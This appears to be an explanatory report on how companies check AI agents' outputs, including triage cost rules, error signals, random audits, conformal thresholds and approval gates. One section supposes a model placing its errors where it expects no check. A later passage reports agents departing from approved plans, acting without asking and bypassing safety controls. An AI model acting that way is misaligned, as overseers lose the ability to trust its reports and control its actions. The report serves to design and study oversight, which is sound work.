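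It is less clear that a more capable model causes the extra volume. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied an individual's output by 1.46, well below the raw doubling. Three new models came out during the period, but the researchers could not separate their effects from the general growth in use. When He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. The study therefore supports the claim that companies produce more with AI and review less of it, but not that each better model makes them do so.

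Reviewers commented slightly more on AI-written code than on other code from the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to approve it. Evidence from public code is mixed. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the repositories of 224 organisations, people reviewed AI pull requests less often by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people. Review seems to suffer mainly when one person submits a lot of work or a team produces more than it can read,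 and less because reviewers trust AI code in particular.

### Longer tasks and wider permissions

People also give more capable models bigger jobs, so each error can do more damage. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

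A time horizon measures what a model can do under test conditions, and companies may delegate much less or much more than that. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so a company that always assigned tasks of that length would have a 50% error rate with every model, however good. A better model makes fewer errors on the same work, but the error rate may not fall at all if the company gives it harder work.

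An early mistake in a long task can also do more damage, because later steps may depend on it. If the contract agent misreads an end date and only writes a report, one entry is wrong. But if it also calculates the deadline, drafts the notice and updates the purchasing plan, someone has to find and correct the mistake in all three.

Permissions matter at least as much as length. Suppose the agent at first only reports on contracts, and each undetected error costs $1,000 on average because the company sometimes notices it before a deadline. The expected loss is $20,000 with the old model, which leaves 20 undetected errors, and $8,000 with a better model that leaves 8. If the company then lets the better model send termination notices itself, and an undetected error now costs $5,000 on average, the expected loss rises to $40,000 even though the volume of work and the detection rate have not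 changed.

There is less evidence about permissions than about task length. The company that He and colleagues studied began to approve some pull requests automatically towards the end of the period, so some code reached the product without a person's agreement. That is a real increase in delegation, but at only one company, which was enthusiastic. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

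### Could a model put its errors where nobody looks?

The argument so far has not depended on whether the errors are deliberate. But a model that could predict which claims a reader will check could do more damage with the same number of errors by putting them in the others.

For this to happen, training or the task must reward the model for a false claim, perhaps because a complete report is rated higher than one with admitted gaps. The model must also have some clue about what gets checked. For instance, the contract agent may have access to the deadline program that recalculates dates, but find nothing that tests its account of a clause's legal effect. Finally, the model must be able to act on this difference, by taking care over the dates and inventing an answer about the clause when the text is difficult.

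Suppose a company checks half the fields in each report and catches 80% of the errors in those fields. If 100 errors are spread evenly over all the fields, it catches 40. If 90 of them are in the unchecked fields, it catches only 8. The error rate and the quality of the check are the same, but undetected errors rise from 60 to 92. The company would not notice, because the checked fields would contain fewer errors and the agent would appear to have improved.

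Ordinary training can produce the same pattern without deception. If developers reward a model for passing certain checks, training removes the errors those checks catch and may leave other errors in place. Missed exceptions could then become a larger share of the remaining errors just because nobody tested for them.

Models have shown some of the abilities they would need to choose where to err based on what they expect people to check. They can distinguish tests from other situations better than chance, and METR found faked tool calls in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Neither result shows a model making that choice. The persuasive explanations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment don't show it either, because preference training could produce them without any information about the reader's checks.

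A researcher could test this possibility by telling the agent that certain fields will be checked, choosing those fields at random each time, and then checking every field. If the errors moved to whichever fields the agent had been told would not be checked, its expectation of a check would be the likely cause. Finding more errors in the fields a company leaves unchecked would be much weaker evidence, because companies tend to automate the easy checks first and skip the difficult fields.

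### When the checker has the same blind spots

A company short of reviewers will often use another model to check the work, and that model improves too. Whether this solves the problem depends on how many errors the two models share. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) offers an economic theory of what happens as models improve in professional services, such as legal advice or auditing, where a provider promises compensation if AI-assisted work turns out to be wrong. The client must establish that the work was wrong to collect, so the promise is worth little if the client's checker tends to miss the errors that the provider's model makes.

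Bauer divides errors into idiosyncratic ones, which one model happens to make, and common ones, which come from shared training data or methods. Let κ be the share of errors that are common, ξ the probability that the checker shares the blind spot when an error is common, and θ₀ the probability of establishing an error when no blind spot gets in the way. The checker then succeeds with probability θ₀ on idiosyncratic errors and θ₀(1 − ξ) on common ones, so overall

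d = θ₀ [(1 − κ) + κ(1 − ξ)] = θ₀ (1 − ξκ)

Bauer's central assumption is that progress removes idiosyncratic errors faster than common ones, so κ rises as models improve. With θ₀ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.4, a rise in κ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the detection rate from about 61% to 51%. Making the checker more thorough raises only θ₀. Even with θ₀ = 1, a checker with ξ = 0.5 would miss half the errors if all of them were common. Bauer therefore recommends rules to prevent the checker from sharing a provider, training data or underlying model with the system it checks.

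The theory predicts that the detection rate will fall as models improve, but the number of undetected errors can fall too. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% in this example, undetected errors per 1,000 outputs fall from about 39 to 20. For a fixed volume, the number can rise only if common errors become more frequent in absolute terms, and in the paper's calibration they become less frequent as models improve. Shared blind spots make progress less useful than it looks, but undetected errors would increase only if the volume grew or the work became harder.

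Clients may also struggle to get compensation for errors. If a failure can be established only half the time, the provider would have to promise $200,000 per failure to cover a loss of $100,000. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a promise so far above the actual loss, and the provider may not have the money. Bauer notes that insurers have been able to exclude liability related to generative AI from general business policies since January 2026. With ξ at 0.4, a credible promise is possible in twelve of 24 combinations of service and country when insurance pays, but in only four when it doesn't, assuming that providers' own capital is 15% of the insured amount. If their capital is 25%, a credible promise is still possible in ten combinations without insurance. Clients who can't recover their losses lose more from each undetected error, even if the error itself is no worse.

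These numbers illustrate the theory rather than test it. Nobody can observe ξ, because providers rarely disclose which models they use, and Bauer assumes how fast the share of common errors grows. The starting value of κ, 0.6, comes from Kim and colleagues' measurement of how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is not the share of errors that are common. Bauer describes 0.6 as an order-of-magnitude figure. Bauer is the sole author of this working paper, runs a compliance advisory firm, and declares that interest. Bauer says the theory would be refuted by, among other things, evidence that checkers built in different ways make independent errors, or that the share of common errors doesn't grow as models improve.

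A separate part of the model gives another reason for more human review. Bauer assumes that experts keep their skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it through disuse. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of forgetting, the share of work that must pass through human review to maintain the skill is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With φ = 1 and an illustrative γ of 0.01, h rises from 9% at a failure rate of 10% to 20% at 4% and 50% at 1%. The better the AI, the more work people must review to encounter the same number of instructive failures. As evidence that skills can decline, Bauer cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres. The rate at which doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI routinely. The formula depends on people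 learning only from real failures, but the company's lawyer could also practise on planted errors or read some contracts without the agent's report.

### Why better models may still need less checking

The strongest counterargument is that error rates can fall a long way. On MATH500, OLMo gets 671 of every 1,000 questions wrong and DeepSeek-V3 gets 15 wrong. Even if nobody caught any of DeepSeek-V3's errors, those 15 would be fewer than the 62 that go undetected with OLMo in the best case. DeepSeek-V3 could leave more undetected errors than OLMo only if people used it for more than four times as many questions. If a company does a fixed amount of work, such as reviewing 120 contracts each year, an improvement of that size would reduce undetected errors without any extra checking.

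Model verifiers have an advantage of their own, because a model can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it cannot produce. In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the old answers but kept much of the ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither produce nor recognise the answers for obscure facts, could only recognise them for somewhat better-known facts, and could usually do both for widely reported ones.

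A model can therefore help check facts that it has learned too poorly to state reliably. This advantage shrinks as the model learns the facts well enough to state them, although it should also make fewer mistakes. This kind of check doesn't help with the contracts, since a second model has no information about their terms until it reads them.

Better models can also move work into forms that software can check. Bauer exempts formal proof, compilation and reconciliation with independent records from the theory, because such checks don't share a model's blind spots. A persuasive explanation also has no effect on a proof checker. As models get better at writing formal proofs, the detection rate for faulty steps can approach 100% in more kinds of work, though people still have to check the formal statements.

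The contract agent can benefit in a smaller way. The program that recalculates its deadlines can handle 12,000 contracts as easily as 120, and it will catch a wrong subtraction as easily from a strong model as from a weak one. But it can't catch an exception the agent overlooked in clause 22, so the lawyer's reading time still has to grow with the number of contracts unless the agent overlooks such exceptions less often.

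## Which outputs should be checked when not all can be?

At five minutes per contract, the lawyer can review only 24 of the 120 contracts in two hours, so somebody has to choose which 24. Choosing which outputs get a time-consuming check is called triage. The best choice depends on how likely the model's entry for each contract is to be wrong, how likely the lawyer is to notice the mistake, and how much harm the mistake would cause.

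### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the detection rate of the check, L the loss from an undetected error and c the cost of the check. A check prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the check catches it, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of entries are wrong, the lawyer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $20. If a missed deadline costs $3,000, a review saves 0.02 × 0.80 × $3,000 = $48 on average, so it is worth doing. If a missed deadline costs $500, a review saves only $8 and isn't worth doing. The break-even error probability is c/(d × L), where c is the cost of a review, d is the share of wrong entries the lawyer catches, and L is the loss from a missed deadline. It is about 0.8% for the $3,000 deadline and 5% for the $500 one.

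False alarms add a cost. If the check flags a share f of correct entries and each false alarm costs A to sort out, the condition becomes

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·A > c

Suppose the lawyer wrongly questions 5% of correct entries. If each false alarm takes $100 of work to clear up, false alarms cost an average of $4.90 per entry reviewed, and the $3,000 contract is still worth reviewing. If each one costs $600, perhaps because the company sends a needless termination notice, the average rises to $29.40. That leaves $18.60 of the $48, which is less than the review costs.

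When errors are rare, false alarms can cancel out most of the benefit of checking. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, finds that checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly when many citations are bad or when a person later filters out the false alarms. Rule-based tools do a similar job for a fraction of a cent per citation, about a hundredth of what a language model costs.

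How likely an error must be to justify a review varies a great deal between uses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, even if reviewers catch every error, a review is worthwhile only when the model is more than about 64% likely to be wrong.

An expensive check can become affordable if a cheaper one first selects which outputs need it. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses a screening step to decide which outputs a language model reviews in full. Suppose a $1 screen flags 70% of wrong contract entries and 10% of correct ones, and a lawyer reviews only the flagged entries. If 2% of entries are wrong, the lawyer reviews 11.2% of all entries, and the average cost per entry falls from $20 to $3.24, including the screen. If the screen and the lawyer make unrelated mistakes, together they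 catch 56% of the errors. For the $500 contract, this saves an average of $5.60 per entry, which is more than the combined checks cost, whereas a full review of every entry would cost more than it saves.

Sometimes losing a good output is worse than letting a bad one through. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers searches in which valid solutions are rare and an expert reads whatever the verifier passes. It recommends first limiting the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects, then filtering out as many invalid ones as possible. If 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier rejects 5% of those, the expert reads about 22 candidates for each valid one kept when the verifier filters out 80% of the invalid ones, and about six when it filters out 95%.

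### Choosing under a fixed budget

If the lawyer has more worthwhile reviews than time, the best ones to start with are usually those that save the most per dollar. The figures here are invented:

| Contract | p | d | L | c | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence with two amendments | 6% | 80% | $3,000 | $40 | $3.60 |
| Cleaning contract, badly scanned | 10% | 90% | $500 | $20 | $2.25 |
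| Machinery lease under foreign law | 15% | 20% | $20,000 | $400 | $1.50 |
| Paper supply on standard terms | 1% | 80% | $3,000 | $20 | $1.20 |

The lease is the most likely to be wrong, and an error in it would cause by far the largest loss. It is still only third in line for checking, because a lawyer who doesn't know the foreign law would miss most of the errors.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking. It multiplies the risk of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. They assembled 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and simulated a review of 144. When they ranked answers by risk alone, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong, but fixed rules could correct only about 43 of them. Fixed rules could correct about 102 of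 the 144 selected by the full ranking.

The benchmark favours this ranking because it gives credit only for restoring the right answer. A reviewer gets no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer without replacing it, although striking out a wrong entry in the contract report would often prevent the loss. When Park, Kim and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the fuller ranking also left more harm unreviewed. In one run it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding for review, because these are hard to fix. The researchers, who work for the company Tynapse, assigned the ratings for impact and ease of repair themselves.

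### Signals of a likely error

The company may know that 2% of entries are wrong, but to choose which ones to check, it needs some signal of which are likely to be wrong. To rank entries, the signal only has to put wrong ones ahead of right ones. The cost rule also requires the probability that each entry is wrong.

The easiest signal to get is the model's **stated confidence**. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Larger models can do better. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence separated its right trivia answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.76 they got from the probabilities of the words in the answer.

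*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests frontier models on multiple-choice questions and grades them by Brier score, the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367, and two models did better than the human tester. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' judgments fit their stated confidence better than earlier models' did, but a judgment can fit the model's confidence and still be wrong.

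Stated confidence is a poor guide to which of two models to trust. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8 out of 100 and it got 84.3% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89.3 and got 97.1% right.

**Disagreement between repeated answers** can help show which outputs to check, but measuring it takes more compute because the model has to answer each question several times. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters about 6,100 questions on company filings and sampled eight more answers to each. When all eight matched the original answer, it was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. Nearly two thirds of Qwen3-8B's errors were unanimous, compared with only about one in eight of Llama-3.1-8B's. Disagreement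 is therefore a much better signal of error for a model whose mistakes vary than for one that repeats the same mistakes.

**Semantic entropy** refines this signal by treating different wordings of the same answer as one answer. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 for four small models on trivia. But for Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, so the score could not separate those answers.

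**Token entropy** needs only one answer. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the contract agent assigns a probability of 90% to "60" as the notice period and 10% to "90", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if each number had 50%, and 0 if one number had all the probability. Low entropy means the model puts most of the probability on one continuation, which may still be wrong.

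**Answer length** is easy to measure and can predict errors about as well as more elaborate signals. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.70 on three open models. Semantic entropy reached 0.66 to 0.69, and no signal was best for every model.

A company that runs a model itself can use a probe to read the model's activations. Wang's probe predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the model is lying. A reviewer who checked the 20% of answers the probe ranked most suspicious would find 38% to 45% of all errors, compared with 32% to 37% using the model's own true-or-false check. A probe trained on one set of financial questions did noticeably worse on another, so it needs retraining for each task.

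The **execution record** can also help reviewers choose which outputs to check. In another test, Sánchez gave agents a folder of financial documents and limited how long they could search before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit in about a fifth of its runs and was right in 44% of those, compared with 88% of the rest. Checking only the runs that reached the limit would have covered 54% of its errors. Accuracy also fell as questions required more linked look-ups. With the full folder, every agent got at least 91% of two-step questions right, but between 38% and 71% of five-step questions. This evidence comes from a paper by one author at a company, using 41 invented questions, and an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on the automatic grader. Still, an entry that combines a contract with two amendments seems sensible to check early, even if the agent is confident.

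### Can text alone reveal an invented answer?

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that some inventions leave no usable trace in the text. Their example is the question of what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should give its conclusion. If it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. Their first theorem shows that a model that receives only the question cannot reliably do both:

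1. The model has no information about which case is real, so it replies with the same probabilities in both.
2. Let ε be the failure rate allowed. If the study exists, the model must give the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
3. If it doesn't exist, the model must decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
4. One reply cannot do both, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. But they must also add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5.

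In the second theorem, the model can consult documents that might reveal whether the study exists, but the supervisor who rewards its answers has a limited budget for checking them. If checking a plausible invention would exceed that budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer, whether the answer is true or invented. The reward is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the change that training makes to the model. Mason and Anand conclude that training cannot teach the model to give this answer when it is true and decline when it isn't. Adding judges doesn't help if each receives only what the previous one passed on, but a later judge who goes back to the original evidence can avoid the problem.

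Both theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. A real model learned from text written in the actual world, so it may well have learned of a widely cited study. The first theorem therefore matters mainly for facts too obscure to have left a trace in training. For the second, the Lean proof covers only the step from identical observations to identical changes in training. The conclusion that the model can never learn the right behaviour rests on an informal argument, which leaves open whether a model could learn when to decline by training on cases that are easy to check, and then apply this to harder ones. Neither theorem rules out a check that fits the budget, such as opening the paper contract at clause 14.

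The theorems also don't show that token entropy solves the problem. The first theorem assumes that the model assigns the same probabilities to its replies in both cases, which makes the entropy the same too. Finding out whether entropy helps in practice requires experiments.

### What entropy adds to a checking budget

Mason and Anand tested this with 200 questions. Half had known answers, including 20 about surprising truths, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other half had no right answer because they were about invented people, papers and events, fabricated citations, or things nobody could know. A model got credit for correctly answering a question that had a known answer or for declining one that had no right answer.

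Four small models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) each answered all 200, and 75.8% of the 800 replies were acceptable. The researchers then used different signals to choose which replies to check, and replaced any invention they found with a refusal. The first and last rows of this table are calculated for comparison, on the assumption that a check corrects every error it covers.

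| How replies were chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Checking a random tenth of the replies catches, on average, a tenth of the errors, or 2.4 of the 24.2 percentage points. Using entropy to choose which tenth to check catches 5.9 points, nearly two and a half times as many. The gain is worthwhile because entropy adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model, but about three quarters of the errors still get through.

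The advantage over length is 2.5 to 3.9 points, and it may be smaller in practice. To rule out length as a shortcut, the researchers balanced the test set so that right and wrong replies within each category had similar lengths. This made length less useful for telling right replies from wrong ones, but an engineer has no reason to avoid using length where it works.

Citations were an exception. The models wrote fabricated references with low entropy, apparently because the format is easy to imitate, and real ones with higher entropy, so ranking by entropy would send the real references for checking first. Looking up whether the source exists avoids this and raised accuracy slightly at the two larger budgets. The size of this reversal is unclear because the published list of question types includes invented citations but no matching group of real ones.

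A more basic problem is that the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the signal. In one place, and again in the caption to its comparison of answerable and unanswerable questions, it says that fabrications have low entropy. Another caption says that plausible fabrications have high entropy and known facts have very low entropy. Only the second description fits the claim that citations reverse the usual pattern. An engineer should use examples with known answers to establish whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication, because a ranking used backwards performs worse than random choice.

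Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 in these models, so they tended to be more confident about things they made up than about facts. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary trivia, so this pattern probably depends on the kind of question and perhaps on the model.

Some of the paper's other figures are less relevant to triage than they appear. Entropy's AUROC of 0.757 measures how well it separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not right replies from wrong ones. The first automatic scorer was only 68.8% accurate, so the researchers replaced it with fixed rules combined with Qwen3 4B, one of the models under test. One author reviewed 80 of the new labels and agreed with 75.

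Mason and Anand also tested five other models through commercial services, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. Entropy computed from only the five most probable tokens at each step separated the two kinds of question with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88. The signal therefore also appears in larger models, but there is no budget table for them. Many current frontier models don't provide next-token probabilities, so their users must rely on stated confidence, repeated answers, length and the execution record. A model that has learned to decline may also write "I don't know" with very low entropy, as low as when it states a well-learned fact.

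### Random audits

If the lawyer uses triage and reads only the entries that look doubtful, errors in the others go undetected, so the lawyer can't tell how many there are. A random audit gives every entry the same chance of review, so the lawyer can use its results to estimate the error rate for the cost rule.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. An audit that finds no errors in 300 random outputs therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no errors. If the audit of 300 finds three errors, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

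This limit on the error rate holds only for the outputs the company sampled from. An audit of last month's English contracts doesn't cover next month's Spanish ones, or a new version of the agent. The limit also assumes that the lawyer notices every error. If the lawyer notices only 80% of them, the limit after a clean audit of 300 is about 1.25%.

Checking even half of a small batch gives limited reassurance about the rest. Suppose the lawyer checks a random 60 of the 120 entries perfectly and finds no mistakes. The lawyer can then be 95% confident only that the other 60 contain at most four.

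The lawyer can combine both methods by reviewing everything that triage selects and a random sample of the rest. If triage selects 20% of entries and 8% of those are wrong, while 0.5% of the sampled entries are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%. Averaging all the reviewed entries together would overstate the rate, because the lawyer reviewed a larger share of the suspicious entries. Similarly, *Jev-LiteMAS* warns against estimating the error rate from tests with planted errors, because the experimenter chose how many outputs would be wrong.

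A random draw also gives an agent no way to predict which entries the lawyer will read.

### Errors that no reviewer can settle

Even a perfectly random audit can mislead if the reviewers leave out the cases they can't decide. Suppose they can settle 90% of entries, and 1% of those are wrong. In the other 10%, which turn on questions such as the legal effect of an unusual clause, 11% are wrong. The true error rate is

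0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

but the audit reports 1%. From the audit alone, the company can conclude only that the rate is between 0.9%, if every unsettled entry is right, and 10.9%, if every one is wrong. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but leave this range as wide as before.

If the company could reliably measure the agent's honesty and found that it reported its doubts truthfully, the company could ask which unsettled entries the agent was unsure about and give some weight to the reply. Without such a measure, the company has little reason to assume that the agent is as accurate where nobody can check as where somebody can. The unsettled entries are probably the hardest, so even an honest agent would misread them more often.

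Another review by the same lawyer may not be worth its $20 cost either. If the lawyer would catch only 5% of the errors in these entries, a review saves only 0.11 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $16.50, even though the entries are 11 times as likely to be wrong. The company would do better to use a check that catches more errors, such as asking the supplier to confirm the terms in writing. It could also reduce the loss by giving notice early whenever a renewal is in doubt.

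### Letting the system hold back answers

A system can withhold doubtful outputs instead of sending them to a reviewer, an approach researchers call selective answering. It returns an answer only if a risk score, such as semantic entropy, is below a threshold. A stricter threshold should lower the error rate among the answers it gives, but also reduce coverage, the share of questions it answers.

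Phillips and colleagues used questions with known answers to find the highest threshold that kept the error rate among answered questions within the target, then tried that threshold on new questions. Using entropy scores, Ministral 8B could not reach a 15% error rate on biomedical questions without declining nearly all of them. Under stricter targets, the actual error rate stayed well above the target because too many wrong answers had low entropy. Adding a probe trained on right and wrong answers brought error rates closer to the targets. The four models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

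Conformal methods also set a threshold on past data, but they do it in a way that provides a guarantee. One version, applied to the contract agent, goes like this:

1. Collect 99 of the agent's past entries that turned out to be wrong, and compute a risk score for each.
2. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest.
3. To let through at most 10% of wrong entries, take the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. In general, for n past errors and a target share α, this is the score in position k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
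4. Release a new entry only if its score is below the threshold, and send the rest to the lawyer.

If a new wrong entry comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the first ten places, so it goes unchecked at most 10% of the time. If 2% of entries are wrong, unchecked errors make up at most 0.2% of all entries, and the lawyer may miss others among the entries checked.

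The guarantee holds however poor the risk score is, but with a poor score the lawyer has to check more correct entries. With random scores, the system would send the lawyer about 90% of both the correct and the incorrect entries. With a good score, it would release most of the correct ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other conformal methods, which return a set of possible answers or remove doubtful parts of a longer text. Removing too much makes the output less useful.

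The 10% is also an average across all kinds of error, so the system might let through 2% of wrong end dates and 30% of wrong legal conclusions and still meet its target. The same paper notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite data. A company that cares most about legal conclusions can set a separate threshold for them if it has enough past errors of that kind.

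The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could change places without affecting the probabilities. Several ordinary events break this:

- The company upgrades the agent, and the new model's remaining errors have lower risk scores than the old ones did. If 30% of them now fall below the threshold instead of 10%, undetected errors triple for the same error rate.
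- The company starts using the agent on leases as well as supply contracts, and the score works less well on leases.
- The 99 past errors come only from entries that looked suspicious enough to review. Errors that looked fine are missing from the data, so the threshold is too high and lets through more than 10%.

This guarantee still holds if only the error rate rises. If 6% of entries are wrong instead of 2%, and the wrong ones have the same spread of scores as before, at most 10% of them still go undetected. But that is now up to 0.6% of all entries instead of 0.2%, so the company has three times as many undetected errors.

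*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) both address new data that differs from past data. A common remedy is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which works only if there are enough such cases. If the company had never handled a lease before, it could not predict how the agent's errors on leases would score by reweighting its old supply contracts. It would have to send the first leases to the lawyer and collect the errors found before setting a threshold.

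## How is checking organised in deployed systems?

If the company wants the lawyer to read its first leases, it needs software that withholds them until the lawyer has read them, a lawyer with enough time, and somebody who notices when either is missing. Engineers build such systems from gates, which are points that an output cannot pass until a stated check succeeds. A gate has to come before anyone acts on the output, because a lawyer who finds a wrong notice period the day after the cancellation went out can report the mistake but not prevent it.

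### One contract, from reading to cancellation

Suppose the company wants to leave Harlow Paper, whose agreement ends on 31 March 2027. The agent reads the folder and fills in an entry with the end date, the 60-day notice period, and the sentence in clause 14 that provides for renewal. It cites the file and page for each.

Ordinary software then runs the automatic gates. It checks that the quoted sentence is on the stated page, that the execution record contains the text of every page in the folder, and that the deadline of 30 January follows from the other two fields. Each gate needs a rule for checks that can't finish, for instance because a page is badly scanned. The engineer should send those entries to the lawyer, because letting them through would mean that entries pass unchecked whenever a gate breaks.

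The Harlow Paper entry passes all three gates, but the folder also holds an amendment, and the triage rule sends every amended contract to the lawyer. The lawyer sees that the amendment raised the notice period to 90 days and moves the deadline to 31 December 2026. The automatic gates could not catch this error because the agent had received the amendment but failed to apply it.

The agent now drafts the termination notice but has no permission to send it. The mail software holds the draft until the purchasing manager approves it. The approval covers that exact text, recipient and date, and lapses if the agent changes any of them. Approving a plan in advance is weaker because the agent can depart from the plan. In the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 11.5% of the reported failures were departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. Another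 4.2% were consequential actions taken without asking, and 1.3% involved bypassing a safety or security control. These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, but they are a good reason to withhold permission instead of telling the agent to ask first.

The system stores the agent's original entry, the model version, a fingerprint of each file, the lawyer's correction with the page it came from, and the name of the person who approved the notice. Shortly afterwards, the lawyer reviews a random sample of the entries that triage let through. The timing of this review depends on the contracts' deadlines. If a contract needed notice by 31 December and the lawyer samples it in mid-January, it is too late to fix an error.

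Suppose the sample turns up another contract whose amendment the agent ignored, and the triage rule missed it because somebody had saved the amendment under the wrong name. Somebody has to correct that entry, search the stored records for similar cases, recheck them, and tell everyone who received the old report, because the wrong deadline may already be in a calendar or a purchasing plan. The engineers can then add a gate that identifies amendments by their content.

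| Stage | What goes wrong without it | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|
| Source pointers | Software has nothing to compare, and the lawyer has to search whole contracts | The team that runs the agent |
| Automatic gates | The lawyer spends time on arithmetic and missing files, or overlooks them | An engineer who can block the report |
| Triage | The lawyer reads in folder order and runs out of time | The legal department, which knows what an error costs |
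| Human review | Misread clauses and ignored amendments stay in the report | A named lawyer |
| Approval of the action | The agent ends the wrong contract | The manager who answers for the contract |
| Stored record | Nobody can trace related errors or show what the lawyer checked | Somebody other than the agent's team and the reviewers |
| Later sampling | The error rate among unreviewed entries stays unknown | Internal audit, or a lawyer from another team |
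| Correction | Old errors survive in plans and calendars | One named person with a list of everyone who received the report |

A small company may have one lawyer and no audit department, so one person will do several of these jobs. The most important separation to keep is between the people who want the report finished and whoever can hold it back.

### Who should set the gate?

Suppose the purchasing team pays for the reviews, and its manager's bonus depends on finishing reports quickly. In the earlier example, a $20 review of a contract with $3,000 at stake saved the company $48 on average. If only a quarter of any loss comes out of the team's own budget, the same review saves the team $12, so the team has a good financial reason to skip it. In general, a team that bears a share s of the loss gains from a check only when

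s × p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of an error, d the detection rate, L the loss from an undetected error and c the cost of the check. The company as a whole gains whenever p × d × L > c. Every check that meets the company's condition but not the team's is one that the team will tend to drop, even if everybody on it is careful and honest.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common after management set a target for output, though the study can't show that the target was the cause.

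If a compliance department decides what gets checked, and is blamed for errors but not for delays, it will want a lawyer to read everything, including contracts where the review costs more than it saves. It also knows less than the purchasing team about where the agent goes wrong. A sensible arrangement is for the people accountable for losses to set minimum requirements, such as the highest acceptable rate of undetected errors and the list of actions that need approval. The team that runs the agent then chooses how to meet them. Either side can propose an exception, but the other must agree to it, and each exception needs a named person responsible for it and an end date.

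### What organisations say they do

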